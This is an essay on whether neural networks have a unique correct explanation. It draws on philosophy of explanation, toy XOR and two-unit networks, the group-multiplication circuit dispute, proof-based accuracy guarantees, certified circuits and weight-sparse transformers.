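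Quine later became less sure of part of the thesis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he called it a "conjecture" that whole sentences can have equally correct translations with different overall meanings. He remained confident that the reference of individual words is indeterminate, because one can replace every object with a stand-in and adjust the descriptions to match, so that the changes cancel out.

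### Three questions about a network

Someone who studies a network has access to nearly all the facts about it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, point out that its developers know the architecture, the training method, the training data and every weight, and can run any experiment on it. If two explanations agree about every activation and every intervention, nothing else in the network could decide between them. In practice, researchers have tried only a tiny share of the possible interventions, so explanations that seem equally good may differ on one that no one has tried.

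Questions about causal structure, meaning what changes when someone alters part of the network, have definite answers if they specify the alteration. When both inputs of the XOR network are on, changing h₁ from 2 to 1 makes the output −1, so a prediction of 0 is wrong. Yavuz's 12 neurons affected a model's answers about capital cities under one replacement but not under another, so whether they matter depends on what replaces their activations.

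Asking which algorithm a network uses also requires specifying which variables the algorithm may contain and how to read them from the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that without limits on the reading, almost any algorithm for the task will fit. Once these are specified, the weights often determine which algorithm the network uses. For example, the XOR network rules out "at least one, and not both" if the network's output has to equal the algorithm's answer exactly.

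Sometimes, though, the weights don't determine which variables an explanation should use. In the earlier example, a layer passes two numbers, a and b, to a layer that adds them. We can describe the network as computing a + b or, using the rotated variables p and q, as computing 1.4p − 0.2q. Both descriptions are right about every activation and every intervention. They conflict only if we add to each the claim that its variables are the ones the network really uses, and no fact supports either claim. This resembles Quine's stand-ins, because the new weights cancel out the change of variables. If the layer applied a ReLU to a and b, the choice of variables would no longer be arbitrary. A network can therefore be indeterminate in one layer and not in the next.

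The names people give to a network's parts can depend on facts outside the network. Opus 5.5 named one output "bird", but the experiment's list of labels showed that the output stood for aeroplanes. Consulting that list is like finding a backup of a Java file.

Other names lead to different predictions about new inputs. Kästner and Crook describe how Olah and colleagues found neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that seemed to detect curves. To test whether the neurons were instead detecting a limited set of curved objects, the researchers made artificial images. They found that the neurons responded to curves of any colour, filled or unfilled.

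In Breakout, "the ball" and "the square that contains the ball" apply to the same inputs on every board, so no experiment could favour one name over the other. The same is true of "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part". But the choice between such names makes no difference to what anyone would predict.

### Training data as the source

If a trained network does have a source, the training data are an obvious candidate. Andrej Karpathy proposed this in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In what he calls Software 2.0, the source code usually consists of a dataset and a network architecture, and training turns them into the final network much as a compiler turns ordinary source code into a binary.

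Developers treat a network's training data much as programmers treat source code. When a network fails on rare cases, developers add labelled examples of those cases and train it again rather than edit its weights. A programmer likewise edits the source and recompiles. Losing the dataset therefore makes a network harder to rebuild or improve, as losing the source code does for a program.

Training can also be many-to-one. The nine weights of the XOR network give the right answer for all four inputs. In the simplest kind of training, the weights don't change when the error is zero, so further training on the same examples would have no effect. No one could tell from the weights whether training had stopped as soon as it reached them or continued for another hour.

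But the dataset for XOR is just a table of four inputs and their correct outputs, and it doesn't mention counting. Here is another network with the same architecture that also fits the table:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

y = h₁ + h₂

Its first unit is on when only x₁ is on, its second when only x₂ is on, and neither unit counts anything. Karpathy's source is the same for both networks, but their algorithms differ. Which algorithm training finds, if either, depends on details such as the random starting weights. Huang and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. Their nine string-reversing models differed only in their random seeds, but gave four different programs.

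If the source also included the starting weights, the order of the examples and the training code, it would in principle completely determine the trained weights. But repeating the training would only reproduce those weights, which an interpreter already has.

A Java source file is both what the program came from and a readable account of its steps, while training data are only what the network came from. Recovering the data would show what the developers wanted the network to do and could help with particular questions. For example, the training text showed that "utions" never follows "IN", so the connection between them in the small language model was not useful. But the data would not show how the network works. Karpathy concedes that training leaves "large networks that work well, but it's very hard to tell how".

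### Explanations already in the network

The source might instead be something that training creates inside the network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that trained networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They call this the Explanatory View Hypothesis. Their main reason is that networks work on inputs that were not in their training data, which requires a network to have learned some regularity in the data and to reflect it in its internal structure.

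They call the ideal account of this structure the network's "ur-explanation". A researcher's explanation is "explanatorily faithful" if the activations it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own. This requires more than correct outputs. When both inputs to the original XOR network are on, the counting description correctly predicts that h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1. A description based on the second network would give the right output but predict 0 for both units.

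Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the ur-explanation is unique. They start from Hilary Putnam's argument that the success of science would be a miracle if scientific theories were not at least roughly true. By the same reasoning, a network that predicts new data well probably has internal variables that correspond to something real. They then apply the argument to researchers' explanations of the network. If an explanation predicts what happens at every layer and correctly identifies what the activations represent, it would be a strange coincidence if it were not close to the ur-explanation.

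One test of whether activations represent a property has three requirements. The activations must contain information about the property, the network must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to make the network get the property wrong. The "carry" variable in Llama 3.1 8B seems to meet the first and third requirements but not the second, because removing its two directions barely affected the model's addition.

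The argument gives some reason to think that a successful explanation is roughly right, but it doesn't show that two successful explanations must be the same. In one of Méloux and colleagues' networks, two mappings passed every interchange test, although one placed "at least one" in neuron P and the other placed it in neuron R. Ayonrinde and Jaburi could reply that the ur-explanation includes both neurons and that each mapping describes part of it.

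This reply may be right, but a complete explanation may not be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that every network has a "straightforward explanation", which lists every step of its calculation for a given input. This list is perfectly accurate but usually too long to help anyone understand the network. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and researchers can leave out different things.

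Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation depends partly on what the interpreter already understands and wants to do. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision", and add that one must also choose how to measure precision. So a network could have a single ur-explanation but several equally good explanations that people can read.

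### A mechanism too large to read

Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that readable explanations of large models exist. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay on the website AI Frontiers, they write that it is only an assumption that AI reasoning consists of specific processes a person could grasp. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, about a billion times as much space as a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could probably have built a much smaller model instead.

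Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton about networks that recognise pedestrians. He said that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, programmers would have solved the problem long ago. On this view, much of a network's size comes from handling unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation would leave those cases out, even though they are often where a system fails dangerously. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying larger patterns of activity instead, as meteorologists predict the weather without following every molecule.

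The curve detectors in InceptionV1 are evidence that parts of a network can have short explanations. Their circuit has more than 50,000 weights, but Olah and colleagues described its algorithm in a few sentences. One of the researchers used this description to set the weights of a new circuit by hand. The new circuit responded to images much as the original did, so the description had captured most of what the circuit does. Kästner and Crook argue that larger networks also contain patterns that recur many times, so researchers need not examine each weight separately.

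However, detecting curves is a small part of classifying images, and people already had a word for curves, so success there doesn't show that the rest of the network has an equally short description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "Explanatory Optimism" to mean the idea that people can understand most or all of what matters in a network's behaviour. They consider it necessary for the field's success, but they call it a conjecture and don't argue that it is true.

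If Hendrycks and Hiscott are right, a large model may lack a unique explanation because no explanation meets the standard, rather than because several do. Suppose standard S requires an explanation to be nearly perfect and to fit on a page. For a large model, E_S(w), the set of explanations that meet S, may then be empty. The model would still have a definite causal structure, but no one could describe it accurately on a page.

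Lowering the required accuracy could then allow many explanations. For example, a network might follow one main rule with ten equally common exceptions, while the page explaining it has room for only the rule and three exceptions. Three exceptions can be chosen from ten in 120 ways, so there are 120 explanations of about the same length and accuracy. They don't contradict each other if each is labelled as incomplete, but two people who relied on different pages would expect different behaviour in some of the unusual cases.

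### Several levels at once

Some explanations differ because they answer different questions. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply them to neural networks. For the XOR network, they look like this:

| Level | Question | Answer for the XOR network |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What is it working out? | Whether exactly one input is on |
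| Algorithmic | What steps does it follow? | Count the inputs that are on, then subtract two if both are on |
| Implementation | What carries out the steps? | Multiplications, additions and two ReLUs, using nine weights |

All three answers are correct. Explanatory pluralism is the view that a system can have several correct explanations, none of which has to be the real one. The best explanation depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to guarantee that a network will never do something may need far more detail than someone who wants to monitor it or roughly change its behaviour. Kästner and Crook similarly describe mechanisms as nested. A network's behaviour comes from several parts working together, and each part has smaller parts that a researcher can examine.

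Pluralism explains why some of the alternatives researchers find are harmless. The programs Huang and colleagues extracted from a single model were often longer or shorter versions of each other, so a person could accept both.

Pluralism doesn't make every explanation correct, however. The two readings of the circuit with neurons P and Q are at the same level and have the same purpose, but they predict different outputs for the same intervention, so at least one of them is wrong.

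### Without an author

One standard for judging a decompiler is how close its output is to the original source. Shypula and colleagues could count how many characters separated a decompiled function from the programmer's version. Explanations of most trained networks, including GPT-2, cannot be judged this way because there is no original text to compare them with. The exception is a network whose weights someone designed from a written plan.

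A decompiler that prints *for* when the programmer wrote *while* is wrong about what the programmer typed, even if its output compiles to identical bytes. Explanations of a neural network that differ only in wording cannot be wrong in this way, because there was no original wording to recover. Whether an explanation is correct depends on what happens inside the network, which the interpreter can examine directly.

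However, someone explaining a network's weights lacks a simple check that is available in decompilation. If decompiled source code recompiles to the original bytes, it must be right about every step the virtual machine takes. No compiler can turn a description of GPT-2's mechanism back into GPT-2's weights. The hand-made curve detector was a partial substitute for this check, but it reproduced the original circuit's responses only approximately.

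Programmers' habits can't guide the explanation of weights either, but training may favor some solutions over others. Kästner and Crook cite a principle from Cao and Yamins, which implies that systems able to do complex tasks efficiently should come to work in similar ways. The evidence from Huang and colleagues' small models is mixed. All ten models that learned to find the most frequent letter gave the same program, but the models that learned to reverse strings did not.

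When the bytecode contains no trace of the programmer's choice, a decompiler can only guess from programmers' habits. An interpreter who knew what training usually produces could instead use that knowledge to decide what to look for first, then check whether this network has it. The check is necessary because even one network can change its method during training, as Huang and colleagues' copying model did.

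## Tests that narrow the set of explanations

When several explanations of a network pass a test, a researcher can apply another. As defined earlier, E_S(w) is the set of explanations that meet standard S for a network with weights w. Adding a requirement to S can remove explanations from this set but cannot add any. However, a badly chosen requirement can remove the best explanation and keep worse ones, as can happen with a network that has two internal units.

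### Two copies of one input

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It argues that interpretability methods are prone to similar false findings, and gives the example of a network with one input, X, which is 0 or 1. Units A and B each copy X, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1.

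The network has four possible circuits, depending on which units a researcher includes. To run a circuit, the researcher sets the units outside it to 0. Each circuit also predicts what an intervention will do. It predicts no effect from changing a unit outside the circuit.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither unit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
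| A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The columns without interventions test faithfulness, and three circuits pass: "A only", "B only", and "A and B". Choosing the smallest rules out "A and B", the only complete description, and leaves the other two tied. No preference that treats the two units alike can break the tie, because swapping them gives the same network.

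Interventions rule out both "A only" and "B only". Setting A to 1 while X is 0 changes the network's output to 1, whereas "B only" predicts that it stays 0. Setting B to 1 rules out "A only" in the same way. These are interchange interventions because they set each unit to the value it has when X is 1.

In a larger network, no one knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, and a backup route may work only on some inputs. Interchange interventions also left 159 perfect mappings in one of Méloux and colleagues' small networks, so researchers have looked for further requirements.

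### Shorter descriptions

One way to refine the preference for small explanations is to charge for mistakes as well as length:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections it needs

A very short explanation that gets many cases wrong then scores badly, as does one that lists every case separately.

For the two-unit network, "the output is A" is shorter than "the output is A or B" and needs no corrections for ordinary inputs, so it ties with "the output is B" as the shortest explanation. If the explanation also has to cover interventions, "the output is A" needs a correction for the case where A is 0 and B is 1, which makes it longer than "the output is A or B". Counting length therefore helps only if the explanations have to account for the right experiments.

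Even then, the shortest explanation may not describe what the network learned, as the XOR formulas with an unnecessary check suggest. An explanation's length also depends on its language. In a language with a word for "exclusive or", the shortest description of the XOR network is that one word, which doesn't refer to counting. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed length, the length of a dictionary, but for a small network the dictionary may be longer than the explanations.

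### A dispute about shuffles

Two teams of researchers explained the same kind of network differently, and a third team worked out why. The networks combined two shuffles into one. For example, swapping the first and third of four cards turns 1 2 3 4 into 3 2 1 4, and then reversing the order gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing first gives 2 3 4 1. Either way, the combined effect is another shuffle. Mathematicians say the shuffles form a group and call combining them multiplication.

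Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways. The network receives two of these shuffles, in order, and has to pick the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other. It has one hidden layer, in which each unit adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to a number that depends on the second, applies a ReLU, and uses the result to raise or lower the scores of the 120 possible answers.

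Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the network multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Every shuffle can be assigned a matrix so that multiplying two shuffles' matrices produces the matrix of their combination. In this explanation, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. To compare the product with each possible answer, it multiplies the product by the inverse of that answer's matrix and adds up the numbers on the result's diagonal. The total is highest for the right answer.

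Their main network used a set of 4 × 4 matrices. For these matrices, this total is the number of cards that the answer sends to the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 5 − 1 = 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 3 − 1 = 2. The network also used a set of 1 × 1 matrices, each either 1 or −1.

Together, the two sets accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden layer's activity that matched the product of the 4 × 4 matrices, the network's error rose from almost zero to 7.55, which is higher than the error of about 4.8 that random guessing would give.

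Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network but found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except with the 1 × 1 matrices. They concluded that most hidden units check where particular cards go. For example, a unit can use these numbers to check whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
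| Added if the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to this place | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Added if the second shuffle moves the card in this place to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

Suppose the first shuffle moves the card from place 5 to place 2. If the second shuffle moves the card in place 2 to place 1, the sum is −2 + 2 = 0. If it moves the card in place 4 to place 1 instead, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4. The sum is 0 exactly when the card that starts in place 5 ends in place 1. Since a ReLU turns negative sums into 0, the network needs another unit with the signs reversed. One of the two units is then active whenever the card does not make this move. Checking all 25 combinations of starting and finishing place identifies the shuffle.

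Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Removing the hidden units that did not fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of them and lowered it to 99% and 98% in the other two. They also reversed the sign of one shuffle's numbers, which should stop the sums from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0%. When they reversed both, which should do no harm, accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing the ReLU with a function that makes negative numbers positive should reduce the error, because one unit could then do the work of two, and the error did fall. They point out that the matrix explanation does not predict this improvement.

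The scores alone could not settle the dispute. If the network checks where each card goes, its score for an answer reflects how many cards that answer sends to the right place. The matrix calculation gives that same number minus one.

### One structure behind both explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues found that both groups had described part of the same structure. Five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space can represent the five places in the row of cards. The 4 × 4 matrix for a shuffle moves these points onto one another just as the shuffle moves the cards. Each hidden unit records a point's position along a certain line. In the example above, the five positions are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4.

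The numbers therefore come from the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues thought. They are also the same for every shuffle that moves a given card to a given place, as Stander and colleagues found. Neither group had explained how the units fit together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the ReLUs multiply the matrices, and Stander and colleagues' account allowed many choices of numbers, some of which would not work. In Wu and colleagues' account, each of the 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of points has a unit, and all 25 units use the same line.

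This also explained why networks learned one of the two available sets of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than the other. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn sets with smaller matrices more often, but these two sets have matrices of the same size. Wu and colleagues showed that the more common set needs at least 25 units and the other at least 100, so the more common set is simpler when measured by the number of units.

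### Accounting for what an explanation leaves out

If decompiled code recompiles to identical bytes, it has left out nothing that affects how the program runs. Wu and colleagues set a looser test of this kind for networks, which has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network.
2. Calculate how far the idealised network's score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other answer.
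3. Calculate the most by which the real network's scores could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the lead is 10 points and the real network could reduce it by at most 6, the real network must get that input right. If it could reduce the lead by 12, the test guarantees nothing about that input. The network's accuracy is provably at least the share of inputs that pass. In the two-unit example, someone who proposed "A only" would have to allow for B, which can change the output from 0 to 1 without A.

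Trying all 120 × 120 = 14,400 inputs gives a perfect guarantee without any explanation, so the test also has to be faster. Under the unified account, the idealised network's lead is the same for every input, so one run is enough to check it.

Wu and colleagues applied the test to 100 networks. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were 100% accurate. Using the unified account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The explanation from Stander and colleagues guaranteed 0% for every network, because the possible reduction was always larger than the lead.

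The 50.4% is an average of very good and very bad results. The unified account guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that 45 networks did not fit their account, either because the units used different lines or because some pairs were missing. For the other 55, the average guarantee was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the patterns that the two earlier groups had noticed, so checking for those patterns would not have revealed the gaps that the test did.

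It also revealed more than the interventions had. Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network they knew the card-checking explanation could not describe, and got similar results. Such a test gives strong evidence against an explanation that fails it, but weaker evidence for one that passes.

A high guarantee from a proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one isn't strong evidence against it. The card-checking explanation was right about individual units even though its guarantee was 0%, and a more careful proof might have given a better figure. A high guarantee also doesn't show that an explanation is unique, since another explanation might have one too. The method would be hard to apply to a circuit in GPT-2 that leaves out 97% of the connections, because the proof would have to establish a limit on their combined effect.

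### Circuits that survive a change of examples

Circuit searches can give different results when the examples change. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) keep only the components that do not depend on such changes. To find a circuit for "African crocodile", they start with a set of crocodile photographs, delete each one with probability 0.6, and run an ordinary circuit search on the rest. They repeat this 1,000 times. They include a component in the certified circuit only if they are 99.9% confident that the search selects it more than 95% of the time.

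The random deletions are what make a guarantee possible. Suppose someone replaces one photograph. In 60% of runs, the method would have deleted that photograph anyway, so the replacement can affect at most 40% of runs. If the search selected a component in more than 95% of runs before, it will still select it in more than 55%, which is a majority. For r changes, deletion probability p and threshold τ, the majority is safe if

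τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this holds for one change but not for two. Protecting against five changes would require deleting about 89% of the photographs in each run, which leaves few for the search to use unless the set is large. With larger sets, Anani and colleagues protected against 59 changes.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. In GPT-2, both kinds got every example of the naming task right, but the certified circuit used 13% of the connections and the ordinary one used 30%. In an image classifier, the certified circuits kept 34% of the components and recognised 95% of test images, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and recognised 83%.

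However, the image results are hard to interpret. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a circuit that assigned every image to that class would have scored 100%. On one set of difficult images, the certified circuits scored 94% while the complete network scored 7%, so the circuits do not accurately describe what the network does with those images.

A stable circuit can also be incomplete. In the two-unit network, a search that always tries to remove A before B will end up with "B only" whatever examples it uses, and that circuit would pass certification. If the choice depended on the examples and the search kept each unit half the time, neither unit would reach 95%, and the certified circuit would be empty. The guarantee covers changes to the examples, but not to the search method or the values that replace missing parts.

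### When two explanations count as one

Some explanations differ only in wording, so a researcher also needs a way to recognise duplicates. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this definition, "A only" and "B only" are different explanations, because a network whose unit B was always 0 could implement the first but not the second.

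No one can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use samples. Given two networks, they make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network, allowing for linear changes of variables. If both networks use the same algorithm, its own variant should be the closer match about half the time. If they use different algorithms, it should almost always be closer. Where q is the share of comparisons in which a network's own variant is closer, the score is

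1 − |2q − 1|

which is 1 when q is a half and 0 when q is 1.

They tried this on transformers that they had programmed to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted to find duplicates. Each algorithm had 100 variants, all at least 96% accurate, so their outputs were nearly the same. Scores were high between variants of the same algorithm, but averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the naming task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two, which agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

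A researcher could use a test like this to avoid counting one explanation twice, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Making the variants also requires knowing which components lie outside the circuit. If the identified circuit omits a backup route, altering the components outside it may change the algorithm.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Developers can train networks that have fewer possible explanations instead of adding tests. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then searched for the circuits that performed 20 simple tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted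 code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value. Nine connections have 2⁹ = 512 subsets, so a researcher could test every subset.

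Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. Suppose the model writes two brackets when the average is above 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets in 10 tokens averages 0.2, so the model closes it correctly. If the list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05 and the model should wrongly close it with one bracket. An unmatched open bracket in a comment before a simple list should make the model wrongly close the list with two.

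Gao and colleagues found both mistakes in the complete model, not just in the circuit. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting failures on new kinds of input is better evidence for an explanation than matching the examples used to find it.

Sparse training does not guarantee a unique explanation. While simplifying the bracket circuit, Gao and colleagues merged some parts that seemed to do the same job, so even this model had some redundancy. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights made sense individually in sparse models, but not in dense ones. But even when a weight has a clear role, another weight can have the same role.

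Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, so Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most advanced models. They tried to connect sparse and dense models by training one of each together, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

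### Explanations that only have to be useful

A pragmatist might reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it predicts what the network will do and helps people change it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a similar view, arguing that researchers should state which questions an explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. They can then determine objectively which explanation is best, although several may tie.

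For some uses, any of the tied explanations is good enough. "A only" and "B only" both predict the two-unit network's output for every ordinary input. An incomplete explanation can also help researchers find a network's mistakes, because they can run the network to check each prediction, as Gao and colleagues did with the brackets. It can also help developers make a small change to a network if they can test the result on all the inputs that matter.

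A test of usefulness also needs a fair comparison. In an experiment reported in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, simple classifiers used the activations in each layer of BERT to tell whether a film review was positive, and they did better than guessing at every layer. But classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT with random weights did about as well, with no statistically significant difference at any layer. So the original classifiers were useful for sorting reviews but gave little evidence about what BERT had learned.

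One working explanation is not enough for someone who wants to remove a behaviour. A developer who trusted "A only" would disable A and expect the output to stay at 0, but B would still produce a 1. One explanation is also not enough to guarantee behaviour on new inputs, because explanations that give the same predictions on every tested input can give different ones when things that always occurred together in the tests occur separately.

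Anani and colleagues' circuits for digital watches show how this could happen. The certified circuit kept neurons that responded to watch faces, while the ordinary search also kept some that responded to hands and wrists. Suppose one explanation is that a network recognises watches by their faces, and another is that it uses the wrist. Both predict the same result for every photograph of someone wearing a watch, so testing more of these photographs won't separate them. But they predict different results for a watch in a box or a bare wrist, so a single photograph of either could rule out one explanation.

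A researcher who keeps all the surviving explanations can look for such cases in advance. If every explanation in E_S(w) makes the same prediction, the choice between them doesn't affect that prediction. If their predictions differ, the researcher can test that difference next. "A only", "B only" and "A and B" make the same predictions for ordinary inputs but different ones for what happens when A is disabled, so the researcher should try disabling A before relying on any of them.
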